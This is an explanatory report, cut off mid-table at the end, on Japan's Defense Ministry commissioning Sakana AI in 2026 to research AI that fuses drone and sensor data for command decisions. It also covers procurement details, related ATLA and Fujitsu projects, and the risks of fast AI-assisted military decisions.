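# Japan's commission to Sakana AI for a military intelligence analysis system

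## Who is Sakana AI, and who commissions defense research in Japan?

In March 2026 Japan's Defense Ministry commissioned Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup less than three years old, to research how artificial intelligence could combine and analyze battlefield information. The intended user is the Ground Self-Defense Force (GSDF), the land service of the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's armed forces. The commission drew attention mainly because Sakana AI was the country's most valuable private startup and was known for academic AI research, not military work.

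### From the ministry to DISTI

The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA) is the part of the ministry that buys equipment and runs defense research. Within ATLA, the Defense Innovation Science and Technology Institute (DISTI) looks for civilian technology that the SDF could use. Sakana AI announced on March 13, 2026, that it had won a DISTI tender, according to Corey Lee Bell, who covers Japanese and Korean defense for the Australian trade outlet ADM.

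DISTI opened in October 2024 in Ebisu Garden Place, a Tokyo office complex. In a November 2025 talk reviewing its first year, *防衛イノベーション科学技術研究所 １年間の成果と今後の課題について* (Katayama, 2025), its director gave two American agencies as models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research that may well fail but would change a great deal if it worked. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) finds technology that companies have already developed for civilian customers and tries to get it to American forces quickly. Katayama argues for following them because ARPANET, the network from which the Internet grew, and the satellite navigation system GPS changed both military operations and civilian life. Katayama concludes that defense and society at large now need much the same technology. This is easier to accept for AI models than for ceramics that survive hypersonic flight, since software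 that summarizes a company's paperwork can also summarize a patrol's reports, though how reliably it can do so is a separate question.

The institute calls its main line of work "breakthrough research" and runs it on two tracks.

The innovative track is modeled on DARPA. ATLA hires an outside program manager who knows a field of civilian science well. The manager works out the idea, sets the goal, proposes which laboratories and companies should take part and then supervises them, while ATLA signs the contracts and its staff help with the paperwork. According to ATLA's brochure on the track, *革新型ブレークスルー研究*, a project begins with up to two years of exploratory research, in which the team settles the rough direction and draws up a plan. The project is then assessed in a stage-gate review before up to three years of full research, with prototypes and demonstrations. Current projects include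 a microwave device for use against distant drones and a faster way to make solid rocket fuel. In another project, closer to Sakana AI's field, a team trains a recognition model on large amounts of unlabeled sensor data and then adjusts it with a small number of labeled examples.

The March commission belongs to the demonstration track. Bell describes this track as inspired by DARPA, but DISTI's own staff name DIU as the model, which fits the track's use of existing civilian technology. The task is to combine pieces from startups and other outside suppliers into something a unit can use, as early as possible. Projects start from a problem that a unit has reported, a startup's pitch or a prize competition, and DISTI selects what it expects units to use. ATLA's *実証型ブレークスルー研究の進捗について* (2025) gives the aim as use by units about three years after a project starts.

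Two earlier contracts on this track went to companies that are not traditional arms makers. Asia Air Survey, a mapping company, is developing a system that shows a commander the terrain, each soldier's position and an AI estimate of their physical condition on phone-like terminals fed by wearable sensors. ATLA's slides include photographs from consultations at the GSDF's Fuji School and with its 1st Airborne Brigade. Digital Recipe is adapting a commercial AI model to analyze foreign disinformation.

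Bell describes an effort to reach beyond the hardware-centered companies that have long supplied the SDF. In late February 2026, ATLA announced a "Fast Pass Procurement" program for startups. It also gave cash prizes to eight small firms and independent developers after an open contest in which thousands submitted algorithms for simulated air combat. Large companies still get orders. Fujitsu holds a two-year ATLA contract for an experimental system in which several specialized AI programs work together to help commanders decide faster, so Sakana AI is not the only supplier working on the problem. Katayama, the director, said the remaining tasks include better matching of startups with the defense industry and the people who operate equipment, and finding outsiders able to manage research with a fixed purpose.

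### What a research commission buys, and when

ATLA buys equipment such as radios and vehicles by specifying a product, checking the delivery and handing it to the troops. When it commissions research, it instead pays an outside party to investigate a question the agency has set. The result is knowledge, often supported by a prototype. Katayama's chart of defense research places the breakthrough tracks before two further stages, development and equipping, in which a technology becomes something the SDF fields. A research commission is therefore not an order for a system, and if the ministry likes the result, it still has to decide to field it, find the money and contract for it. The demonstration track shortens this process but does not eliminate it.

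A commission also differs from a subsidy, by which the state supports work that the recipient has chosen and leads. The distinction now matters at DISTI because of a separate program that the institute runs for basic research, open to universities, public institutes and companies. ATLA names the themes, outside experts pick the proposals, officials stay out of the research, and the researchers may publish freely. The program had funded research through commissions, and in fiscal 2025 ATLA added subsidies, which Katayama describes as support for work that researchers direct themselves. Applications rose from 203 in 2024 to 340 in 2025. Phoenix TV (2026), in *日本防卫省拟改革科研体制 扩大与大学及民间企业合作*, reported from Tokyo that they reached about 560 in 2026, of which some 291 came from universities and similar bodies. The ministry now plans to use subsidies as a rule, to draw in more universities. It is also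 studying a new public body to oversee defense innovation, arms exports and domestic production. In Sakana AI's project, by contrast, DISTI is the customer, and the work is supposed to end in something soldiers use.

Dates in Japanese government contracts refer to the fiscal year, which runs from April 1 to March 31 and is named for the calendar year in which it begins. Official documents usually count by the emperor's reign, so fiscal 2027 appears as Reiwa 9. The March commission is to run through fiscal 2027, or until March 31, 2028 at the latest. Sakana AI announced it in the last weeks of fiscal 2025, so the company has about two years. If DISTI meets its usual three-year target, counted from the announcement, units would be using the system by early 2029, roughly a year after the research ends. The gap would be shorter if the institute counts from an earlier budget decision.

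Ministries submit their budget requests at the end of August, the government normally settles a draft budget in December, and parliament votes on it before the fiscal year starts in April. The Defense Ministry filed its request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), on August 31, 2026. It asked for about ¥9 trillion in spending under its defense buildup plan and put AI first among nine priorities. It listed other items without amounts, because the government is rewriting its three main security documents and will set those amounts while drafting the budget. As of early December 2026, the total for fiscal 2027, the commission's final year, is therefore still undecided.

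### The company

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in July 2023. Ha, the chief executive, led Google's Brain research team in Tokyo and before that traded derivatives and ran interest rate trading for Goldman Sachs in Japan. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ito, now chairman, began as a diplomat in Japan's foreign ministry and later held executive posts at the marketplace company Mercari and at Stability AI. These details come from Sakana AI's own profile. Work began in December 2023, with the three founders as the only staff, according to company slides that Japan's economy ministry published (METI, 2025).

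A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, summarize and write. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Through the early 2020s, the reliable way to improve these models was to make them bigger and train them longer on more data, which takes computing power and electricity that few Japanese companies can afford. Ha told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by SpaceWar, that in AI "everyone's kind of doing the same thing" and that a newcomer who did the same had a low chance of success, especially in Japan.

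Sakana AI chose instead to improve and combine existing models. *Sakana* is Japanese for fish, and the name refers to a school of fish, whose simple members behave intelligently as a group. One of the company's methods imitates evolution by mixing parts of publicly available models and keeping the best of the resulting models. Another, called distillation, trains small models to imitate large ones so that the small models can run on a phone without a connection. A third project, the AI Scientist, automates research, from having an idea and running an experiment to judging the result and writing it up. The company now sells Fugu, a model that divides a task among other companies' models, and Namazu, a model adapted to Japanese. It also offers Marlin, an agent that works on a research question for hours and returns a report.

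The company has recently moved somewhat closer to the approach it first avoided. At a symposium in October 2026, Ha still argued that ever larger models are not the only way forward, but announced that Sakana AI would train its own models from scratch, according to the company's published record (Sakana AI, 2026). The first, a small one, is due in spring 2027 if all goes well. The company had none of these models when it won the March commission.

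Sakana AI passed a valuation of $1 billion about a year after its founding. In November 2025 it raised $135 million at a valuation of ¥400 billion, or about $2.6 billion, as eWeek reported in *Sakana AI Becomes Japan's Most Valuable Unicorn* (a "unicorn" is a private company worth over $1 billion). Sakana AI later announced an investment from Google, but the ¥400 billion valuation was still being cited a year after the November round. *消息称 Sakana AI 最早 2027 秋 IPO* (Yang, 2026) gave that figure in its summary of a Nikkei Asia report that the company had hired Goldman Sachs to advise on a stock market listing. *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (Jiji Press, 2026) also cited unnamed sources for a listing in autumn 2027. Ha told TechCrunch that the company had no near-term plan to list and that the reported timing and valuation were speculative, according to *Sakana AI Begins Work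 on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026).

### Banks first, then defense

In 2025 Sakana AI sought customers in finance and government. It began projects with the banking group MUFG and the broker Daiwa, and TechCrunch's *Sakana AI raises $135M Series B at a $2.65B valuation* lists defense, intelligence and manufacturing as the fields it planned to enter next. The company had already started on defense by then. In August 2025 it held its first open house for applied engineers, which it advertised with hard problems in finance and defense. About 70 people attended in person and more than 200 online.

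Sakana AI's first public success in the field came in March 2025, at a competition on biological threats and disinformation held jointly by ATLA and DIU. Sakana AI reported winning one of three awards among 60 companies, but according to Katayama, two American firms, PHC Global and PeakMetrics, took the first prizes, and Sakana AI received an award for effort because its written proposals had passed screening in both categories. The award still brought the company to the attention of DISTI, which uses such competitions to find suppliers.

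Two months later, Ha made the political argument at a Tokyo news conference. Ha said that AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries" as American policy turned inward, and that Japan should be able to build the systems it needs for defense and cybersecurity (The Japan Times, 2025). Ha's company hopes to build those systems, so the argument also promotes its business.

Sakana AI gave more detail about its proposals for the military in November 2025, when Motoki Sato, the head of its defense business, spoke at ATLA's annual technology symposium. His slides, Sato (2025), *防衛分野における最先端AIの活用*, divide the work into two parts. The first is drones that interpret their own camera images and act on them, using models small enough to run on board. This relates to command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces.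 The second is intelligence analysis, especially of open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. In any kind of intelligence work, staff collect raw material, process it into usable form by translating or sorting it, analyze what it means and report to decision-makers. Sato proposed applying the AI Scientist's cycle to this work, with software that plans a question, searches, scores what it finds and drafts a report.

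Each half has since led to a contract, and news reports do not always distinguish the two. DISTI's March commission is aimed at command and control in the field. In the summer of 2026, Sakana AI announced separate work for the Defense Intelligence Headquarters, the ministry's central intelligence organization, to survey and test AI functions for its analysts. Faisal's mention of a research contract "in July" refers to this work. Sakana AI lists the two projects separately in its announcement of Sakana Defense, the subsidiary it set up for such work on November 27, 2026. The company could also win a larger role than either contract provides. *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to put Japanese-developed AI into the SDF's command and control systems, and that Sakana AI's is among the candidates.

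## What did the agency commission in March 2026?

DISTI asked Sakana AI for a system that combines images, sound and other data from land, sea and air to help commanders decide faster. It also asked for a small vision-language model for drones and portable terminals. The price, contract date and exact list of deliverables remain unconfirmed.

### The two aims

Bell, who worked from the company's press release, says the system is a primary aim of the project. It should speed up tasks such as allocating resources and so make Japan's command and control more effective.

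The aim, as Bell reports it, covers both combining data and allocating resources. Suppose a drone films three trucks near a river crossing, and a microphone on the far bank picks up engines. Someone has to combine the data by judging whether the engines belong to those trucks and marking the trucks on a map. They then have to allocate a resource by deciding whether to send the unit's only spare drone for a second look.

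"Resources" could mean fuel, ambulances or reserve troops, or it could mean weapons. Bell mentions neither reading. If it means weapons, the software would help choose what to fire at which target, which is a far more sensitive task.

Bell also calls the project research on "multi-model" data analysis. The term normally means several AI models working together, which is one of Sakana AI's specialties. The description of the data suggests that the intended word was "multimodal", which describes AI that handles several kinds of input, such as pictures and sound. The stated aims don't require the company to use several models.

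The second aim is a model small enough to run on a drone or a portable control terminal, which would make these devices "capable of rapid and efficient situation reporting and information management." The model would generate short reports from camera images.

The commission calls for a single model that can read images and fit a small drone's hardware. Sakana AI had already worked on these abilities separately. At an ATLA industry exhibition in December 2025, it showed TAID, its own version of distillation, which it had used to build TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese language model that reads only text. It had also released a Japanese vision-language model, made by merging existing models, that handles several images at once, but such a model is of little use on a small drone unless it fits the drone's hardware.

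Bell does not describe how the two aims connect. The natural arrangement would be for small models near the front to write reports and the larger system to combine them, because text is much quicker to send by radio than video. If Sakana AI builds it that way, the larger system would receive a small model's mistake as a plain statement, without the picture that might have exposed it.

Bell reports no numerical target for either aim. "Accelerate" could mean cutting an hour's work to fifty minutes or to one minute. DISTI may well have set targets in the contract, but unless it publishes them, outsiders will find it hard to tell in 2028 whether the research succeeded.

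### Is the GSDF the user, and is this intelligence analysis?

Bell names no branch of the SDF in his account of the press release. The company's stated aims do not establish that the GSDF is the intended user, since data from land, air and sea would suit a joint headquarters at least as well as the land service.

The GSDF is still likely to be the first to use the results. Its troops work on foot and in vehicles, where portable terminals are most useful, and DISTI had already consulted GSDF units about Asia Air Survey's system for commanders. ATLA also wants AI in the GSDF's command and control system. Its slides on that research, *意思決定迅速化技術の研究* (2025), describe software that would do part of the analysis that staff now do by hand around a large map. That is a separate project under another ATLA body, the Next-Generation Equipment Research Institute, so it shows that the GSDF is a likely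 customer for this kind of software but is not evidence about the terms of Sakana AI's contract.

The label "intelligence analysis" has a similar problem. Bell writes about data analysis, decisions and command and control, and does not describe the March commission as intelligence work. Translation may explain some of the difference, because Japanese uses one word, *jōhō*, for both "information" and "intelligence". The Defense Intelligence Headquarters is the *Jōhō Honbu*, but the same word is "information" in Bell's description of the tender for its AI contract ("information gathering, information management and analysis"). A Japanese phrase about analyzing *jōhō* can therefore read in English as either ordinary data processing or intelligence work.

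For the March commission, "information analysis" is a safer translation than "intelligence analysis". The first half of the system would work out where an enemy's trucks are, which is intelligence work, but deciding what to send there is part of command. Calling the whole project "intelligence analysis" makes it sound further from military decisions than it is, judging by its stated aims.

### The tender, the contract and the price

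The headline of Sakana AI's announcement reported the start of the commissioned research, which suggests that a contract was in place by March 13.

ATLA's offices publish monthly lists of their negotiated contracts, which they award without ordinary price bidding. DISTI's list for March 2026 contains four contracts, none with Sakana AI. The earliest is dated March 17, four days after the company's announcement. Most likely, DISTI either signed the contract in an earlier month or awarded it through competitive bidding, in which case it would be on a different list.

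The four contracts do show how DISTI buys research:

| Contractor | Subject | Amount | How DISTI chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute for Materials Science | Ceramics for extreme heat | ¥1.2 billion | Best proposal |
| Kozo Keikaku Engineering | Device to control the path of radar waves | ¥644 million | Open call, one applicant |
| Rocket Link Technology | Solid-fuel rocket motor | ¥1.41 billion | Open call, one applicant |
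| Cosmed Pharmaceutical | Study of nutrition that bypasses the gut | ¥28 million | Best proposal |

In the two open calls, DISTI listed the knowledge and equipment a contractor would need and invited anyone who had them to apply. Only one organization applied each time. All four contracts cost at least 99.9% of DISTI's advance estimate, so there was almost no price competition. If DISTI chose Sakana AI in a similar way, "winning a tender" may mean that it had the best proposal or that nobody else applied. The number of rivals it had, if any, is unconfirmed.

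These sums are a poor guide to the price of Sakana AI's work, since an estimate based on them would range from ¥28 million to ¥1.4 billion. The rocket project also belongs to DISTI's innovative track, and software development needs engineers and computing power, not a rocket test stand.

The amount may still be on record, because ATLA does not treat contract prices as secret by default. In its own list for March, ATLA's headquarters withheld the estimated price of inspecting missile-test equipment, because readers could have used it to work out the estimates for similar contracts. It still published the ¥9.9 million it paid Mitsubishi Electric for the job.

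The headline of the March announcement does not include the project's official name, which would make the right entry easier to find, and the commission so far cannot be traced to its tender. The Intelligence Headquarters contract can be traced because Sakana AI's later headline about it quotes the official name in full, and that name matches the ministry's tender notice word for word.

The deliverables are also unclear. For the radar contract, DISTI required a company that could design the device, build a trial version and test it, so a reasonable guess is that Sakana AI will also build and test a prototype. If DISTI receives only a report and a demonstration, without the trained model and the right to change it, the ministry would still depend on the company for anything it wanted to field.

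### Three contracts that are easy to confuse

The ministry was accepting applications for the Intelligence Headquarters contract from March 6 to March 23, so the tender was open when Sakana AI announced its work for DISTI. At the same time, Fujitsu was looking for startups to help with its ATLA contract for AI programs that would act as a commander's "staff officers". Bell covered all three in one column.

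| | March commission | Intelligence Headquarters contract | Fujitsu's "staff officers" contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contractor** | Sakana AI | Sakana AI | Fujitsu |
| **Customer** | DISTI, within ATLA | Defense Intelligence Headquarters | ATLA |
| **Purpose** | Speed up command decisions; put a small model on drones and terminals | Survey and test AI functions for "comprehensive analysis" | Help commanders decide faster with fewer staff |
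| **Data** | Images, sound and other data from land, sea and air | Many kinds of information that analysts collect and manage | Not specified by Bell |
| **Period** | Announced March 13, 2026; runs through fiscal 2027 | Tendered March 6–23, 2026; announced that summer; end date unconfirmed | Two years |
| **Amount** | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The March commission has more in common with Fujitsu's contract than with Sakana AI's other one. Both are meant to help commanders decide faster, and both involve drones. Sakana AI's small model would turn what a drone sees into a report for people, while Fujitsu wants people to be able to give a drone a complex task in plain language. Counting the research at its own institute, ATLA is paying for at least three attempts to speed up command decisions. This is sensible when nobody knows which approach will work, but ATLA could still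 choose another system even if Sakana AI's meets its goals.

### Progress since March

Sakana AI's later headlines mention an interview with one of its defense software engineers and a fifth-place finish in an open-source intelligence contest. In the autumn the company also announced two American senior advisers, the retired admiral Michael Rogers and the former CIA station chief Tom Moran. None of the headlines mentions a prototype, a field test or a result from the March commission.

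That is not surprising less than nine months into about two years of work. Neither the new defense subsidiary nor the company's place among the ministry's candidates, reported in *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit*, is evidence that the research is going well. The ministry could choose a supplier for reasons that have little to do with DISTI's project.

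## What does the Ground Self-Defense Force want AI analysis for?

When a GSDF headquarters plans an operation, staff officers gather around a large map, move markers for friendly and enemy units, and discuss what the enemy might do and how to respond. According to its slides on the research, ATLA hopes that building software for part of this work into the GSDF's command system will help staff finish sooner, give commanders fuller information and leave officers with less manual work.

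### How the staff work, and where the time goes

ATLA describes command as a cycle of observing, judging, deciding and acting. Soldiers call this the OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act"), an idea from the American air force officer John Boyd. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has adjusted to the last move.

Suppose a regiment has to hold a river crossing for three days. Its staff start from the mission, the area, the length of the operation and an estimate of the enemy's size. They look for key terrain, such as high hills, ports and road or rail junctions, and trace the routes the enemy could take to reach it. They list what each side could do, then wargame by pairing one enemy option with one of their own and working out how the fight would go. The commander compares the results and picks a plan, and the units carry it out.

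ATLA identifies judging and deciding as the steps that take time and labor. It doesn't say how many hours either takes, but an example shows why wargaming is hard to finish by hand. Four enemy options and five friendly ones make 20 pairings, which take five hours to discuss at 15 minutes each. If each side can then change course once, with three choices each, there are 180 pairings, which take 45 hours. In practice, staff examine only a few. If the enemy does something they didn't examine, they have to revise the plan during the battle, which ATLA says takes a great deal of time and delays the response.

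### ATLA's own research

ATLA's advance evaluation of its research on speeding up decisions, *令和４年度 政策評価書* (2022), put the cost at about ¥4.3 billion from fiscal 2023 to 2026. The agency is developing the software in three parts, each with its own method.

The software follows explicit rules from GSDF manuals to study the terrain and list possible actions. It draws the enemy's likely approach routes on the map and circles the key terrain, and officers correct the result.

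For the wargame, ATLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. One AI plays the enemy and another plays the GSDF. The developers ask soldiers how units should behave, then change the rewards and the area where units may move until the play looks realistic.

The last part uses the results of many wargames to forecast how the battle will develop. Commanders can set how much weight to give to destroying the enemy, avoiding losses and holding ground. For example, suppose plan A destroys 60% of the enemy and loses 30% of the regiment, while plan B destroys 40% and loses 10%. If the score is the enemy's losses minus the regiment's own, the plans tie at 30 points. If the commander counts the regiment's losses double, plan A scores 0 and plan B scores 20, so plan B becomes the recommendation even though the forecast is the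 same.

Australian Defence Magazine, reporting on the symposium where ATLA presented the project, wrote that officers were helping to train a large language model. ATLA's slides describe only rules and reinforcement learning, which have different weaknesses. For example, a rule-based program doesn't invent a hill, as a language model might, but it misses any danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

ATLA builds the software in short cycles because much of what staff officers know appears in no manual, so it could not write a complete specification in advance. A manual can define key terrain, but an experienced officer may also know which riverbank turns to mud after rain. Officers who try a working prototype notice details they would miss in a design document. Each month the developers choose some functions, build them and show them to users, and the GSDF's staff office and units join a review.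 Larger tests follow about every six months.

ATLA asked users whether the terrain software found all the necessary key terrain and routes, and whether its choices were sound. Both ratings rose considerably after the developers acted on users' comments. This is good evidence that the software's analysis now looks more like the work of trained officers, but not that those officers' plans would succeed. The slides include no measurement of time saved. ATLA's logic model for the project, a one-page chart of its intended results, includes in-house tests of whether the analysis is sound for operational use.

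People are still in charge of each step in this design. In *ＡＩに係る超長期的取組の方向性*, Kubo and Kikuchi (2025), two researchers at the GSDF's training and research command, distinguish this kind of help from a later stage in which AI runs the whole cycle. They describe that stage as a very long-term prospect and say this is their personal view.

### What Sakana AI's research could add

ATLA's software helps with judging and deciding, but someone has to give it the enemy's size and position. Sakana AI's system for combining images, sound and other data would help most with the step before, observing. In the river example, it could report that the enemy has brought up a second column of trucks, and the staff could then rerun the wargame with a larger enemy force. No public document says that ATLA plans to connect the two systems, but Sakana AI's would produce the kind of information that ATLA's needs.

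Fujitsu's project is related to ATLA's, despite their separate contracts. Fujitsu (2026) describes its task as research on cooperating AI agents "based on an existing rapid decision-making experimental device prototype", and the prototype's name suggests a link to ATLA's own research on decision speed. Fujitsu's agents would divide up the work of a human staff, so that one might watch supplies, for instance, while another examines enemy options. Fujitsu's listed goals include speed, better information gathering, lighter workloads and labor savings.

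Sakana AI could supply these agents with current reports from drones. Its work on resource allocation may also overlap with theirs, since an AI staff would presumably recommend where to send a spare drone or reserve unit. If both companies deliver their systems, ATLA will have to choose one for these recommendations or decide what officers should do when the two systems' recommendations differ.

Asia Air Survey's system serves much smaller units. It displays the company's "red relief" map, which shows slopes and ridges in a single image that is easy to read on a small screen. Soldiers can also mark a point and send it to other terminals. The system takes in data from drones and wearable cameras, and it uses commercial hardware and software that is standard in the United States and NATO, according to DISTI's slides. DISTI consulted GSDF units about the system, including the Fuji School, which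 trains infantry, artillery and tank troops, and the 1st Airborne Brigade, the parachute force.

Sakana AI's small vision-language model would have an obvious use here. A soldier who sees three trucks now has to mark their location and describe them. A model on the terminal could draft "three trucks, stationary, east bank" from the camera image and attach it to the point on the map. That would save only a minute or so of typing, but this matters when the soldier is under fire.

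### Fewer soldiers and faster wars

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's case for AI starts with a shortage of personnel. The SDF had about 220,000 members at the end of fiscal 2024, compared with an authorized strength of 247,154 in the fiscal 2027 budget request, including 149,111 in the GSDF. Roughly one post in nine is therefore empty. In February 2026, the ministry projected that the SDF would shrink to about 130,000 by 2045 if recruiting and departures continued as in fiscal 2024. Over the same period, the population aged 18 to 32, from which the SDF recruits, would fall from 17.32 million to 12.77 million.

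This calculation, which the ministry calls mechanical, leaves out better pay and changes in the economy. Recruitment rose 14.9% in fiscal 2025, to 11,177 people, according to Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, June 16, 2026*). But civilian employers are competing harder for workers. The ministry's February 2026 slides show 3.70 job openings for every high school graduate looking for work in 2024, up from 1.28 ten years earlier. In its June 2026 briefing, *Transformation of Defense Capabilities*, the ministry called a smaller SDF "unavoidable in the mid- to long-term".

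These figures are a stronger argument for saving labor in general than for this kind of software. Headquarters staffs make up a small part of an army, so faster planning can't fill 27,000 empty posts. It could free experienced officers, who take many years to train, but developing the software also takes up their time because ATLA needs them to review the prototype every month.

The ministry's other argument comes from recent wars. In Ukraine, it saw mass use of drones and a war that goes on for years. The Defense Science and Technology Board (2026), which advises the ministry, adds in its report *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* that results in Ukraine depended on how quickly each side updated technology it already had. This supports ATLA's monthly development cycle at least as much as it supports AI.

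The war with Iran gave a more direct reason for speed. The United States and Israel began their attack on February 28, 2026. A Maritime SDF column, *前例のない航空作戦が示す精密打撃の構造的逆説* (2026), cites an American fact sheet reporting that the operation struck more than 1,250 targets in the first 48 hours. *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) describes a mission that took just over ten minutes.

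In September the ministry published its own analysis of the war. The ministry found that American forces used AI to choose targets and means of attack, and concluded that the SDF must keep up with the speed of American decisions, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). An official warned that the two forces would otherwise have difficulty working together. The ministry also wants to keep humans involved.

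This argument about the alliance is stronger than a general argument for speed. If an American headquarters revises its plan every hour and a Japanese one takes six hours, Japanese units will be acting on plans that their ally has already dropped. Japan is behind the United States in this area. The Defense Science and Technology Board says American companies such as Anduril and Palantir have been testing AI command software with military units for some time. In Japan, the joint staff began work on comparable software with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in fiscal 2024, and the services will try it only after it enters use at the end of fiscal 2026.

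### What the ministry wants to buy

The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes projects based on these reasons, but few of the AI projects have a price yet. *Japan doubled defense spending to counter China* (Yamaguchi, 2026) puts the total only slightly above the ¥8.8 trillion requested the year before. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the final budget could reach ¥10 trillion. The amounts below are for contracts the ministry would sign and may pay off over several years.

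| Item in the request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command | Not yet set |
| "AI Orchestrator", a platform that picks an AI model for each task | Not yet set |
| Breakthrough research, the program behind the March commission | Not yet set |
| Tool for sharing voice, positions and targets between units | ¥11.2 billion |
| GSDF combat command and control systems | ¥17.9 billion, plus an amount not yet set |
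| Stronger defense communications network | ¥47.8 billion, plus an amount not yet set |

The priced items are mostly radios, networks and displays. It is reasonable to buy these first, since a company commander can't receive a forecast on a disconnected terminal. The uncertainty may matter less for Sakana AI than the table suggests. If DISTI signed one contract for the whole period, it has already committed the money for the final year.

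The most important AI item is the system for the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters that has directed all three services since March 2025. The system would combine data, show the current situation and support the selection of targets. *Japan's FY 2027 defence budget request targets AI, unmanned, stand-off capabilities* (Nishanth P and Sankar, 2026) also reports these functions. The ministry would start with existing foreign technology while it strengthens Japanese alternatives. Because the request shows that the ministry wants AI to help choose targets somewhere in its command system, the "resources" in Sakana AI's project could realistically include weapons, but the request doesn't specify whether they do.

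### When does speed help?

Faster analysis gives a unit an advantage only when slow analysis is delaying it. For example, staff might need six hours to analyze a situation, one hour to issue orders and three to move the troops, while the enemy changes position every eight hours. The full cycle takes ten hours, so the troops arrive too late. If software cuts the analysis to one hour, the cycle takes five hours and they arrive in time. Cutting the analysis further, to one minute, would gain little. If bad roads stretched the move from three hours to nine, the troops would be late even with instant analysis.

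ATLA's plan to run wargames before fighting starts is the best use of speed in any of these projects. The software can work through far more pairings than people could, and officers still have time to check the results. When the battle changes, they can update a forecast they already understand.

That advantage depends on what goes into the wargame. Suppose the first reports put the enemy at one battalion when there are really two. The software could play ten thousand games against one battalion and find that the same plan wins nearly all of them. That result would look reassuring, even though every game started from the same mistake. Officers around a map could make that mistake too, but their slower method at least leaves a few hours in which a better report might arrive or a colleague might object.

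The simulated enemy raises a similar problem. If Japanese officers' expectations shape its behavior, it will tend to do what they expect, while a real opponent has good reason not to. In *ジェンダー視点から捉える軍事AI と意思決定・リーダーシップ*, a commentary for the ministry's research institute, Iwata (2026) warns that AI can speed up command while bringing the biases of its data and of existing military habits into decisions. Iwata wants armed forces to keep checking whose experience the data leave out and who can challenge the AI's advice.

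The Iran war provides evidence on both sides. *미국-이란 전쟁 분석* (Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, 2026) credits AI with an unprecedented pace of attack, at about 1,000 sites in the first 24 hours. It also says that the attackers accepted a certain error rate, which led to civilian harm, and that Iran offset much of the American advantage with dispersed command and cheap drones. The war was still going on six months after the first strikes. It was also mainly an air campaign by the side that chose when to begin. A GSDF unit defending an island would have less choice about timing and would depend more on how fast it could move people and ammunition.

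Faster analysis does not necessarily save work, either. The Maritime SDF column argues that better information and more precise weapons let a force attack a wider range of targets, which makes the fighting more intense. A staff that used to consider ten targets a day may then have to consider a hundred, and the additional targets take up the time that AI saved on each one.

In Sakana AI's part of the cycle, the harm from a fast mistake depends on what the commander does with the report. Sending the spare drone to look at trucks that turn out to be tractors wastes part of a battery, and the second look corrects the error. Sending the regiment's only reserve to the wrong crossing could take hours to undo, and nobody can recall a missile after firing it. The Defense Science and Technology Board wants the ministry to speed up its checks on whether decisions made with AI support are sound. Those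 checks would be most useful if they separated reversible orders from irreversible ones, because the few minutes it takes to confirm a report are a small delay only when compared with the harm from a mistake that can't be undone.

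## How can drone and sensor data be turned into reports a commander can use?

Sakana AI has published no design for the system. Bell's account of the March press release gives the system's aims, and the November 2026 announcement of the company's defense subsidiary adds that Sakana AI is studying how a combination of AI technologies can "speed up observation, reporting, information integration, and resource allocation". In order, these four tasks lead from a sensor to a commander's decision. The reference to a combination of technologies also suggests that Bell's term "multi-model" may have been right after all, although the data are multimodal too.

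The details have to come from the company's earlier research and from comparable systems. If a drone spots three trucks at a river crossing, the likely chain looks like this:

| Step | What would happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A drone films the trucks, and a microphone on the far bank records engines | Documented: the system is to combine images, sound and other data |
| Report | A small model on the drone writes "three trucks, stationary, east bank" | Documented as an aim; the format is inferred |
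| Send | The text, with a time and position, travels over a weak radio link | Inferred |
| Integrate | A central system decides whether the camera and the microphone detected the same trucks, then updates the map | Integration is documented; the method is inferred |
| Allocate | The system suggests where to send the spare drone | Documented as an aim; the method is unknown |

The actual steps could differ from those inferred here. The case for running a small model on the drone depends on how poor the radio link is. With a good enough link, a headquarters could receive the video and run a much larger model there.

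### Why put a small model on the drone?

Suppose jamming or heavy traffic limits the drone's link to 10 kilobits per second, while its compressed video requires 4 megabits per second. These figures and the file sizes below are illustrative.

| What the drone sends | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds of video | 15 megabytes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| One photograph | 200 kilobytes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
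| A small crop showing only the trucks | 10 kilobytes | 8 seconds |
| A written report | 200 bytes | 0.16 seconds |

At 10 megabits per second, the same video would arrive in 12 seconds, and there would be much less reason to describe it on board. But if 50 drones shared that link, each would be back to 200 kilobits per second, too little for live video. A long transmission also gives an enemy more time to locate the drone. Sending a small picture with the report, as in the third row, is a sensible compromise because someone at headquarters could use it to check the description.

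The Defense Ministry is applying the same idea in space. In January 2026 it hired NTT Data to build a prototype "tactical AI satellite". According to the ministry's announcement, the satellite is meant to process large amounts of data on board very quickly and pass the results down as far as the "shooter", the unit that fires.

A drone has little room for a computer, so the model has to fit in a small memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the device has to hold all of them. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, 2 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes. Rounding every parameter to one of 16 values cuts that to 4 bits each, or 1 gigabyte in all, plus a little for the scaling factors that the rounding needs. The same arithmetic for some models that Sakana AI has used or built gives:

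| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
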